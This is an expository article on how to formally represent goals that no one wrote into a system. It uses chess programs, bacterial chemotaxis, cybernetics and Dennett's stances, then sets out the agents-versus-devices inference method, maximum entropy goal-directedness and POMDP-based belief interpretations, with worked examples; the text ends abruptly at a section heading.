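# How to represent goals formally in systems where no objective was written in

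## What it means for a goal not to be written in

Some systems have goals because somebody put them there. An engineer sets the temperature a heating system should hold, and a programmer writes the rule by which a chess program scores its positions. Other systems behave as if they pursued goals, although no part of them and no outside instruction specifies one. Bacteria swim towards nutrients, cells rebuild their own membranes, and training can give neural networks tendencies that nobody specified. Philosophers, theoretical biologists and artificial intelligence researchers have tried to express such goals mathematically. They disagree about whether the mathematics describes a fact about the system or a convenient way for an observer to talk about it.

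### A chess program and a bacterium

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed a formula f(P) that assigns a number to any chess position P. A queen counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1, and the program subtracts the opponent's total from its own, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The king counts for 200, more than all the other pieces together, so nothing can make up for losing it. The program looks some moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move that guarantees the best score. Anyone can find such a program's goal by reading the formula in its code.

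*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium that swims towards food, contains nothing like f(P). The cell moves in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* gives durations of about a second for runs and about a tenth of a second for tumbles. If an attractive chemical is more concentrated now than it was a few seconds ago, the next tumble comes later. Runs towards the source of the chemical therefore last longer than runs away from it, and over many runs the cell drifts towards the source.

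*Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) describes the chemistry of chemotaxis. Receptors in the membrane control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. CheY with phosphate attached reverses the motors that drive the cell's flagella, which makes the cell tumble. An attractant inhibits CheA, so the cell tumbles less often. Two slower enzymes then add or remove methyl groups on the receptors until they cancel the attractant's effect. The lag between the fast response and this slow correction works as a short-term memory.

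Biologists can model this machinery in fine quantitative detail, and no molecule in it stands for "get to the food". Food may not even be the goal. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* approaches some chemicals it cannot digest and ignores others that it digests well (recounted in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010). Later experimenters did find that it is attracted to glycerol, one of the foods Adler had listed as ignored, and saw other signs that the cell's metabolism affects where it swims. Colin and colleagues add that the strongest attractants are often the compounds that a bacterium consumes first, but that *Bacillus subtilis* seems to follow amino acids because they lead to plant roots or decaying matter. One biologist could write down the goal as nutrients, another as a certain level of receptor activity, and a third as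 a healthy energy supply, and the wiring diagram alone does not settle which of them is right.

### The basic terms

The *state* of a system is a description of the relevant variables at one moment. In chess, it includes the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. A *policy* specifies which action a system takes, or the probability of each action, after each history of inputs. If only the present state matters, the policy can be written as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s.

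A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes or whole histories, with higher numbers for preferred ones. An *objective function* is a rule for scoring outcomes that is written into a system or its design, and the makers built the system to score well on it. Shannon's f(P) is an objective function. A utility function need not be an objective function, since it may exist only in an observer's notes.

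Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the simplest way of writing a goal as a reward: R(s) = 1 if s is the goal state g, and R(s) = 0 otherwise. The usual measure of success is then the expected value of the sum

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the system reaches g after three steps, at which point the episode ends, it scores 0.9³, or about 0.73.

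All of this assumes that somebody has chosen g. Gershman proposes that objective functions come from a higher-order function, which an agent uses to pick its own goals, favouring those on which it expects to do better than its current estimates predict. This lets goals change with the agent's experience, but a designer still has to supply the higher-order function, so there is still a written rule one level above the goals.

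An *emergent goal*, by contrast, is one that nobody wrote into the system but that an observer attributes to it because of how it is organised and behaves. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around reaching or keeping some outcome.

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose nodes are variables and in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. We can use it to work out the effect of an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside to see what else changes.

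### A thermostat, a mouse and a chemical network

A thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below 20 °C and off when the room rises above it. Its causal graph is a loop in which the temperature affects the switch, the switch affects the heater, and the heater affects the temperature. We know the thermostat's goal because somebody set the dial to 20. It is therefore a useful check on any theory of unwritten goals, since such a theory should at least be able to recover a written one from the outside.

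The mouse comes from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*. It starts in the middle of three squares in a row and goes left or right. There is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. An observer who suspects that the mouse is after cheese gives it a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. Going right then has an expected utility of

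0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left has 0.30. The causal graph runs from the mouse's decision to its position, and from its position to the utility. A mouse that goes right does what a cheese-seeker would do. It also does what a mouse would do that always turns right.

The chemical network comes from *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) and has three reactions: a turns into b, b turns into c, and c turns back into b. Nothing makes a, so it runs out, leaving b and c, which keep producing each other. Suppose that a unit of b converts twice as fast as a unit of c, and that the vessel starts with 30 units of a and nothing else. It will end with 10 units of b and 20 of c. Adding 30 more units of c raises the total, but the amounts settle at 20 of b and 40 of c, which restores the earlier ratio.

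This is a very simplified model of a living thing. Egbert and colleagues stress that a real metabolism needs a flow of energy and material and breaks down without it. The pair b and c only settles into a balance. Still, the model shows, with the fewest possible parts, a collection of components that keeps rebuilding itself with no instruction to do so.

### Purpose explained by feedback

The first influential attempt to make purpose respectable in engineering terms came out of the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering sketches this history in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned what they had learned into a general theory of purpose.

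In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where the goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on its target meets this definition. A clock moves regularly but doesn't qualify, because its movement has no final condition. A roulette wheel doesn't qualify either, because people design it to have no purpose.

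The mechanism they had in mind was negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. For a thermostat with adjustable heat one might write

heat = k × (20 − T),

where T is the temperature in degrees and k a positive constant; the heat shrinks as T approaches 20. The future does not have to reach back and cause the present, since the error exists now and does its work now. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had fallen into discredit chiefly because people took it to require causes later than their effects. They also saw how feedback goes wrong. A light-seeking machine that overshoots and corrects too hard will swing in ever wider arcs, much as a patient with damage to the cerebellum spills a glass of water on its way to the mouth.

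Feedback explains how the room reaches 20 °C and stays there, but it doesn't explain why the owner chose 20 as the number in the formula. Busseniers and colleagues point out that human designers imposed the goals of the early devices in general, including thermostats and anti-aircraft guns. When Wiener's successors extended the theory to organisms and brains, they needed another source of goals. The usual candidate is natural selection, which has removed the lineages that failed to survive and reproduce.

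The biologist Ernst Mayr held that selection has, in effect, written the goal down. In his view, a genetic program encodes the endpoint of a process such as migration, and feedback only makes the process more precise. Okasha (2022) describes this view in *Goal Attributions in Biology* but finds the notion of a genetic program questionable. Another problem is that what a behaviour tracks can differ from what it is good for. Freshwater plankton rise and sink each day in response to light, but selection probably favoured this behaviour for a benefit correlated with the light level, such as escape from predators. Appealing to selection does not by itself settle whether to represent the light level or the benefit as the goal.

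### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) took the observer's point of view, using the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move.

A player taking the *physical stance* would work out the move from the machine's physical condition and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, though people readily take this stance when something breaks, as when they say a computer isn't responding because it has no power. A player taking the *design stance* ignores the materials and predicts the move from what each part of the machine or program is for, assuming that every part works. Good chess programs had already become too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which the player treats the computer as rational, credits it with certain goals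 and information, and asks which move would be best given both.

The same reasoning covers animals. If a mouse can see a cat on the left and cheese on the right, anybody will predict that it goes right, without knowing anything about its nerves. Dennett thought the method would work even on the inhabitants of an unknown planet, provided they had evolved by natural selection, because we could then estimate their needs and expect them to behave in ways that met those needs.

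Dennett claimed only that one can predict such systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, not that they really have any. The choice of stance "is pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". A chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance towards it, while a repairman views the same machine physically. Dennett later reported a programmer's complaint about a rival chess program, that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because one could count on chasing that queen around the board, but no line of the rival program contained such a rule. So even a machine with a written objective can have a further aim that nobody wrote.

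Dennett acknowledged the problem that beliefs and desires have to be ascribed together. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may not want it, or may want it but be mistaken about where it is. Only the creature's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption of good design constrain the two ascriptions.

### Four difficulties for a formal account

A mathematical account of emergent goals must first deal with the lack of a goal variable to read off. A thermostat's goal can be read from its dial, but *E. coli* contains methyl groups and phosphates, and the chemical network contains only amounts of b and c. A goal for either of these systems has to be inferred from its behaviour or organisation, using a rule that itself needs to be justified.

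Many goals also fit the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. A walk to the right is compatible with all of these. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall the classical result that every possible behaviour is optimal for a reward of zero in every state, because all actions are then equally good. They also note that one can credit a rock with the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock.

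The observer also has to choose the boundary of the system. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person feeling the way with a stick may count as ending at the hand or at the tip of the stick. This choice can change the goal. Hunger seems to belong inside the mouse, which gives the mouse a goal that comes and goes during the day. But, as Gershman points out, a modeller can just as well place hunger in the environment, and the mouse then has one constant goal, defined over states that include how hungry it is.

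Finally, the goal may arise together with the system. A thermostat can be identified before asking what its goal is. But in the vessel that held only a, there was initially no pair of b and c for a goal to belong to. The reactions that produced the pair also produced the only thing it could be said to aim at, its own continuation. The standard formalism takes an agent, a list of states and a reward as given, so it has no obvious place for an agent whose own existence depends on what happens.

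Six proposals try to address these difficulties. The first defines a system's goal as the objective that best predicts its behaviour, and measures how much assuming that objective improves the prediction. A second interprets the system's internal states consistently as beliefs and desires that make sense of each change of state and each action. Kenton and colleagues look for systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects, and identify the goal as what the change serves. A fourth proposal, based on dynamics, identifies the goal with a small set of states that the system moves towards from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. A fifth, based on the chemistry of life, identifies it with the upkeep of a self-producing organisation. The sixth derives the goal from probabilities, and treats the states that a system is likely to occupy as the ones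 it prefers.

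## Goals as whatever best predicts behaviour

In Dennett's example, a person playing chess against a computer treats it as having goals because this helps them predict its next move. Some researchers have formalised this practice by defining a system's goal as the utility function that best predicts its behaviour, and its goal-directedness as how much that function improves the prediction. The definition doesn't require looking inside the system, so it applies as readily to a bacterium as to a neural network.

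Any calculation requires an assumption about what behaviour a goal predicts, since few systems pursue a goal perfectly. It also requires a baseline for the prediction to improve on. One of the two main versions of the view compares goals with mechanical rules, and the other compares them with pure chance.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) distinguish two ways of describing the same system. A *device* is a rule that gives a probability for each next output, given the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* is a goal together with a policy that pursues it fairly well. Any system fits both descriptions in some way, so they are compared by how probable each makes the observed behaviour.

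A falling stone is better described as a device than as something with a goal. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly. A goal better describes the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. A thermostat falls in between, because the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". Since the rule predicts the thermostat's behaviour just as well, on this view the goal set on its dial adds little.

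The calculation has three steps. The observer first lists the possible devices and gives each device d a prior weight w(d), with all the weights adding up to 1. The probability of the observed outputs, supposing that the system is some device or other, is the weighted average

M_d = Σ w(d) × P(outputs | inputs, d).

The observer then does the same for agents. For each utility function u on a list, it uses a standard planning method to find the best actions in every situation. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, they average over all values from 0 to 1. This gives a probability for the outputs under each goal. A second weighted average, M_g, combines these probabilities across all the goals.

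Finally, the observer treats "agent" and "device" as equally likely beforehand and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The same rule gives a probability for each goal, so the method can be used to judge both whether the system seems to have a goal and which one.

### Ten moves in a corridor

Suppose a system can move up, down, left or right in a corridor with walls above and below. A red balloon lies at the right end, and green, blue and magenta balloons lie at the left end. Each of the four balloons is a possible goal, with a weight of 1/4. The system moves right nine times and bumps into the upper wall once, which leaves it where it was.

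If the goal is the red balloon, moving right is the only best action at every step, so nine of the ten moves were optimal. Averaging (1 − ε)⁹ × ε over all values of ε gives 1/11 × 1/10. The one mistake could have been any of three actions, which contributes a factor of 1/3. The likelihood of these ten moves under the red goal is therefore

1/3 × 1/11 × 1/10 = 1/330,

and the weight of 1/4 brings it down to 1/1,320. The other three goals all recommend moving left, which the system never did. Together they would add less than two thousandths to this figure, so we can ignore them.

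For the device, take a rule that ignores its input and simply has a fixed probability for each of the four actions. If every set of four probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the likelihood of the ten moves is

6 × 9! / 13! = 1/2,860.

The probability of "agent" is then (1/1,320) / (1/1,320 + 1/2,860), or about 0.68.

The agent description predicts the behaviour better because it leaves less unknown. Under the red goal, only the system's reliability is unknown. The first move to the right has a probability of 1/2, and after three moves to the right, a fourth has a probability of 4/5. Under the device description, the action the rule favours is not known in advance, and the same two moves have probabilities of 1/4 and 4/7.

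This advantage depends on the list of goals being short. With 100 equally weighted goals, 99 of them at the left-hand end, the same ten moves would give a probability of only about 0.08, because the observer would have to pick the right goal out of many more.

### What the grid-world experiments found

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The devices in this test respond to input, and each chooses a move according to what is in the next cell (a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons) and which way the triangle last moved. That makes 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The experimenters steered the triangle themselves and computed how well each description accounted for its path.

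The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon (36 would do) | 83.5 | 72.0 |
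| Heads for magenta, then turns to green | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Most of these results match intuition. Going straight to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The wasteful route to the blue balloon gives higher odds, about 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

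The experiment compared a wall-following rule only with the pursuit of balloons, so the result is no evidence against other kinds of goal. An onlooker might well say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but this goal was not on the list.

Whether the path that changes direction counts as mechanical or purposeful depends on the observer's model of an agent. If the goal has to stay the same throughout, the agent description scores 92.1, far worse than the device description's 64.5, so the path counts as mechanical. If the goal can change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent description scores 30.3 and the path counts as purposeful.

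For the random path, the method gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. But assigning every move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The 0.92 means only that the device description predicted the path less badly than the other one.

### Giving every possible goal a weight

Four balloons are easy to list, but a general method also needs to weigh goals nobody has thought of yet. Orseau and colleagues suggest the *Solomonoff prior*, after Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of inductive inference. It covers everything a computer program can express and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). A goal that takes 10 bits to write has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about one millionth. Simpler goals start with more weight, but no computable goal is excluded.

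The same prior works for devices. If the system follows a rule that takes ℓ bits to describe, the mixture's total log loss will exceed that rule's by at most ℓ bits, however long the observation lasts. The observer's initial bias therefore matters less as evidence comes in.

Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly. It also causes trouble for this comparison between agents and devices, because it doesn't depend on how long a program runs. A single interpreter program of fixed length can take any goal, work out the best actions and print them, and the interpreter and goal together make up a device. If the interpreter is c bits long, calling a system an agent can never save much more than c bits over calling it a device, so the odds in favour of "agent" level off at roughly 2^c, however purposeful the behaviour is.

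Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider the *speed prior*, which penalises programs for their running time. Planning is slow, so describing an agent as a device now incurs a large penalty. The agent description is not penalised for its planning time, which creates the opposite problem: everything may start to look like an agent. To offset this, they propose penalising goals twice as heavily for their length, with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ), but they give no derivation for the factor of two.

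*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) raises a more basic objection. It proves that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some imagined environment with its own test of success. In the simplest construction, success becomes impossible as soon as the system does anything other than what it actually does. If every deterministic system is a perfect agent in this sense, optimality alone cannot separate agents from devices. A prior based on length offers a reply. Writing down the goal "do exactly this" takes about as many bits as writing down the behaviour, so the goal has a tiny weight and saves no bits. But the distinction between agents and devices then depends on the weights. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), makes the related point that the method first needs well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

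*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) simplifies the comparison to how much more likely a policy is to result from optimizing a random reward function than from picking a policy at random.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The second version of the view also uses chance as its baseline. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, 2024) call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. They start from a causal graph, mark some variables as decisions and attach a hypothetical utility function U to others.

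Computing MEG requires predicting how a system would behave if it pursued U, even imperfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take each level of expected utility that some policy could reach and pick the most random policy that reaches it. Randomness here means entropy, the average of −log p over the actions taken, where p is the probability of each action. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming any pattern of behaviour that pursuing U does not require.

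For a single decision d in situation s, these policies all have the form

π(d|s) = exp(β × E[U|d,s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U|d′,s]),

where E[U|d,s] is the expected utility of d and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β expresses how strongly utility influences the choice. At β = 0 the policy is completely random. As β grows, the policy approaches the best possible one, and with a negative β it favours actions that make U low.

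The MEG of a real policy is the average value, over the actions it takes, of

log(probability under the best-fitting β) − log(probability under random choice),

added up over all its decisions. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues work this out for a mouse that sees a piece of cheese either on its left or on its right, with equal probability, and heads towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The policy that best predicts this mouse also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = log 2. Its average log probability is

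0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Random choice gives log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats.

At 0.19 nats of evidence per trial, an observer needs about 24 trials on average before the odds reach 100 to 1 in favour of cheese-seeking over random movement. With the perfect mouse, 7 trials are enough.

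MEG can tell a goal from a habit only if the observed situations vary enough for the two to produce different behaviour. The mouse on the icy floor, whose cheese was usually on the right, scores 0.69 if it always goes right, whether from a taste for cheese or from habit. When the cheese is visible and changes sides, a mouse that always turns right gets it only half the time and scores 0.

### Three properties of the measure

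MacDermott and colleagues prove three propositions about MEG. The first is that multiplying U by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. This matters because a utility function has no natural unit. An older technique, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from behaviour using a similar formula but without a separate β to adjust. If we put U into that formula, the average log probability for the perfect mouse would be −0.13, and doubling U would change it to −0.018, although the mouse and its preferences are the same. MEG avoids this because doubling U halves the best-fitting β.

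The multiplier β can be negative, so a system that minimises U scores as high as one that maximises it. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.19, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent avoidance is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent pursuit. They mention that one could negate the score of any policy that does worse than chance, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. Identifying the mouse's goal, and not just how strongly cheese affects it, therefore requires the sign of β as well as the score.

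The second proposition states that MEG always lies between 0, the score of completely random behaviour, and the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options in each. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the single best or single worst policy for U. Ten choices between two options could therefore yield up to 6.9 nats. If several policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence of goal-directedness, since it could more easily have happened by chance.

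The third proposition is that a system has a MEG of 0 for any utility it cannot affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it chooses actions uniformly at random and predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance.

### Searching for an unknown goal

So far the observer has supplied the utility function U. For an emergent goal, the observer may be able to name only some target variables, such as the position of the cheese or the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues then define MEG as the highest score that any utility function over those variables achieves.

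Their algorithm represents the unknown utility by a neural network, starts with arbitrary values for its parameters and for β, and improves both by repeated small steps. At each step it computes a model policy. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus a softened maximum of the values available next:

Q_t(d) = E[U_t + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(d′))].

The model takes each action d with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q_t(d)). The algorithm compares the model with the real system, raising β if the real system gets more utility than the model and lowering it if the real system gets less. It also adjusts the utility function to give more value to states that the real system visits more often than the model does. It stops when the predictions no longer improve.

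This search can settle on a good utility function and miss a better one, so the result is only a lower bound. The search also requires access to the environment to determine how other policies would have turned out. Recordings of a swimming bacterium would not be enough without a model of where other ways of swimming would have taken it.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. A wind pushes it one extra square upwards 30% of the time. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1.

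In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues took policies that choose randomly with probability ε and otherwise act optimally. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, MEG fell, as expected, from 2.4 to 0.008 for the true reward and from 26.1 to 0.09 for the best utility that the search could find. However, 2.4 is surprisingly low for a system that makes the best move at least nine times in ten. This is probably because MEG's model assumes that serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones, whereas these policies are as likely to step towards the cliff as to make a harmless detour. The model can allow for such serious mistakes only with a small β, and then it predicts the good moves poorly too. Orseau and colleagues' model treats all mistakes alike and would not have this problem, but it would do worse with a system that makes fewer mistakes near cliffs than elsewhere.

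A further experiment widened the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal widens, it becomes easier to reach and gives less evidence of purpose, so the score for the true reward mostly falls. The score found by search stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search found a lower score than the true reward's, so the lower bound can fall short in practice.

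The bottom row is a problem for the definition. The experimenters wrote down a goal of four squares and computed an optimal policy for it. If a system's goal is whatever best predicts its behaviour, then this system's goal is a smaller region that nobody specified. One can accept that the system really aims at the nearer squares, but then the definition does not always recover a written goal from behaviour, even when the system pursues that goal perfectly.

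Means and ends can also be hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, then its MEG for those variables is at least as high as for the target. A system with a goal for next week will therefore appear at least as strongly directed at tomorrow's state of affairs. This lets an observer detect goal-directedness without waiting a week, but the variable with the highest score may be only a means to the system's goal.

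The choice of target variables matters even more. If the targets include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. If the targets leave out the variables the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low. They conclude that a low MEG shows only a lack of evidence for a goal.

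### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on three odd cases. In the first, the mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. From this they conclude that the definition is too permissive. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so it behaves just as it would if it were doing its best to reach the cheese. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

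In a maze with no cheese, nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any, so by the no-influence proposition its MEG for cheese is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed there. They are right, but this is only a minor problem for a measure of evidence. An observer can't tell whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in an empty maze, and a score of 0 for every mouse reflects that.

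The stone scores 0 for the same reason, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. The upper limit also gives this result, because something with only one option can score at most log 1, which is 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard think the proposition may not apply to the black hole, because the mouse's choices lead to different states, even though those states have the same utility. A causal graph could contain arrows from the choice to the mouse's position and from there to the utility, and the proposition covers only graphs without such a path. But its proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility, which is true here, so the score is still 0. The score becomes positive if the observer adds a variable that the mouse can affect, such as how soon it falls in, and considers utilities that depend on that variable. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the verdict depends on how the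 observer sets up the model, but the case does not show that the formula fails within a given model.

They also mention a possible remedy from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), who first estimate what a system is able to do and then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that this method gave results for language models that differed measurably from plain task performance. Under this method, a stone's staying still would not count as evidence for or against its wanting cheese, because a stone cannot move.

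The empty maze does expose a limitation of MEG that the mouse's abilities do not explain. Suppose the mouse wrongly believes there is cheese behind the last wall and searches for it corridor by corridor. An onlooker would say that it wants cheese, and would predict its path well on that basis. Its MEG for getting cheese is still 0, because MEG calculates expected utility in the real maze, not the maze the mouse believes it is in. The formalism of Orseau and colleagues allows for an agent that is uncertain about its environment and learns about it, but the agent description in their experiments assumes full knowledge of the maze. Predicting the mistaken mouse requires ascribing a belief as well as a desire, as Dennett said. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) focus on beliefs instead of comparing how well different descriptions predict behaviour. They ask whether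 the way a system's internal states change is consistent with reading those states as the beliefs of a rational agent with a goal.

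## Goals as consistent interpretations of a system's states

Some researchers define a goal as one half of an interpretation of a system, with a set of beliefs as the other half. The beliefs must change coherently as information comes in, and the system's actions must be the best ones given those beliefs. The researchers ask only which interpretations are *permissible*, meaning that nothing the system does contradicts them, and they expect to find more than one.

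### Reading internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo assume the observer already knows how the system works physically. They model the system as a machine whose internal state m determines its output. The machine then receives an input and moves to a new state, possibly at random.

The observer compares this machine with a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of how to decide without full information. A POMDP has hidden states, actions, inputs and a reward for each action in each hidden state. It also specifies the probability κ(h′, i | h, a) that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and produces input i. Solving the POMDP means finding the actions that maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

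An *interpretation map* ψ connects the machine to the POMDP. For each internal state m it gives every hidden state h a probability ψ(h|m), which the observer treats as the machine's belief while it is in state m. A consistent interpretation has to meet two conditions. One is that beliefs follow Bayes' rule. If the machine in state m takes action a, receives input i and moves to state m′, then

ψ(h′|m′) = [Σ κ(h′, i | h, a) × ψ(h|m)] / P(i),

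where the sum runs over the hidden states h, and P(i) is the probability that the old belief gave to the input. The other condition is that the machine's output in each state is an optimal action for the belief attached to that state. The reward function then represents the goal.

Suppose the mouse searching the empty maze tries corridor A, then B, then C, and its internal state records only how many corridors it has found empty. The observer's POMDP places the cheese in one of the three corridors and gives a reward of 1 for entering the right one, which ends the search. Let the mouse's starting state represent probabilities of 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. When the mouse finds A empty, Bayes' rule raises the probabilities of B and C to 2/3 and 1/3, so the state "one corridor empty" must represent those probabilities. The state "two corridors empty" must represent certainty that the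 cheese is in C. Because later rewards count for less, the best plan is to try the likeliest corridor first. The mouse does this at every stage, so both conditions hold.

Both conditions hold even though there is no cheese, because neither mentions the real maze. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, not correct. The mouse also never has to receive the reward as an input, since the reward is part of the observer's decision problem. If the mouse finds C empty too, it has observed something it considered impossible. Bayes' rule is undefined in that case, and the definition allows any belief to follow.

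The same mouse has other consistent interpretations. A, B, C would also be the best order if the starting probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or if the interpretation referred to water instead of cheese. The mouse's three internal states give no reason to prefer one of these interpretations over the others.

Internal states need not look like probabilities to somebody who studies the machine physically. In an example from Biehl and Virgo, the machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1. If m is 0.5 and input 1 arrives, the new value is

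9/5 − 72/(5m + 60) = 0.648.

Now let m be the probability that a hidden switch is up. The POMDP says that, after the machine's current output, a switch that is up stays up with probability 1/2 and a switch that is down goes up with probability 2/5. The switch will therefore be up with probability 0.45. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 if it is up and 0.4 if it is down, so Bayes' rule gives

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

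The odd-looking formula is Bayes' rule applied to the switch.

### Beliefs without goals

The condition on beliefs comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which considers machines that draw conclusions but do not act or have goals. One of these machines receives two kinds of input and stores only the difference between their counts. An observer can interpret it as inferring which of two possible biases a coin has. A machine that stores both counts can also be interpreted as estimating a bias that could have any value.

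They also found that the condition depends only on which changes of state are possible, not on how probable they are. Suppose any state could follow any other, whatever the input. Every possible successor has to carry the same updated belief, so all the machine's states must carry the same belief. Such a machine has only trivial interpretations, in which it never learns anything.

This is a serious limitation for biology. Methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors are added and removed partly at random. If any methylation pattern could follow any other within one time step, however rarely, applying the condition strictly would leave the cell with a single fixed belief. Biehl and Virgo's definition also excludes systems that follow Bayes' rule only approximately. They say they chose their assumptions for precision, not for biological realism.

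### Teleo-environments

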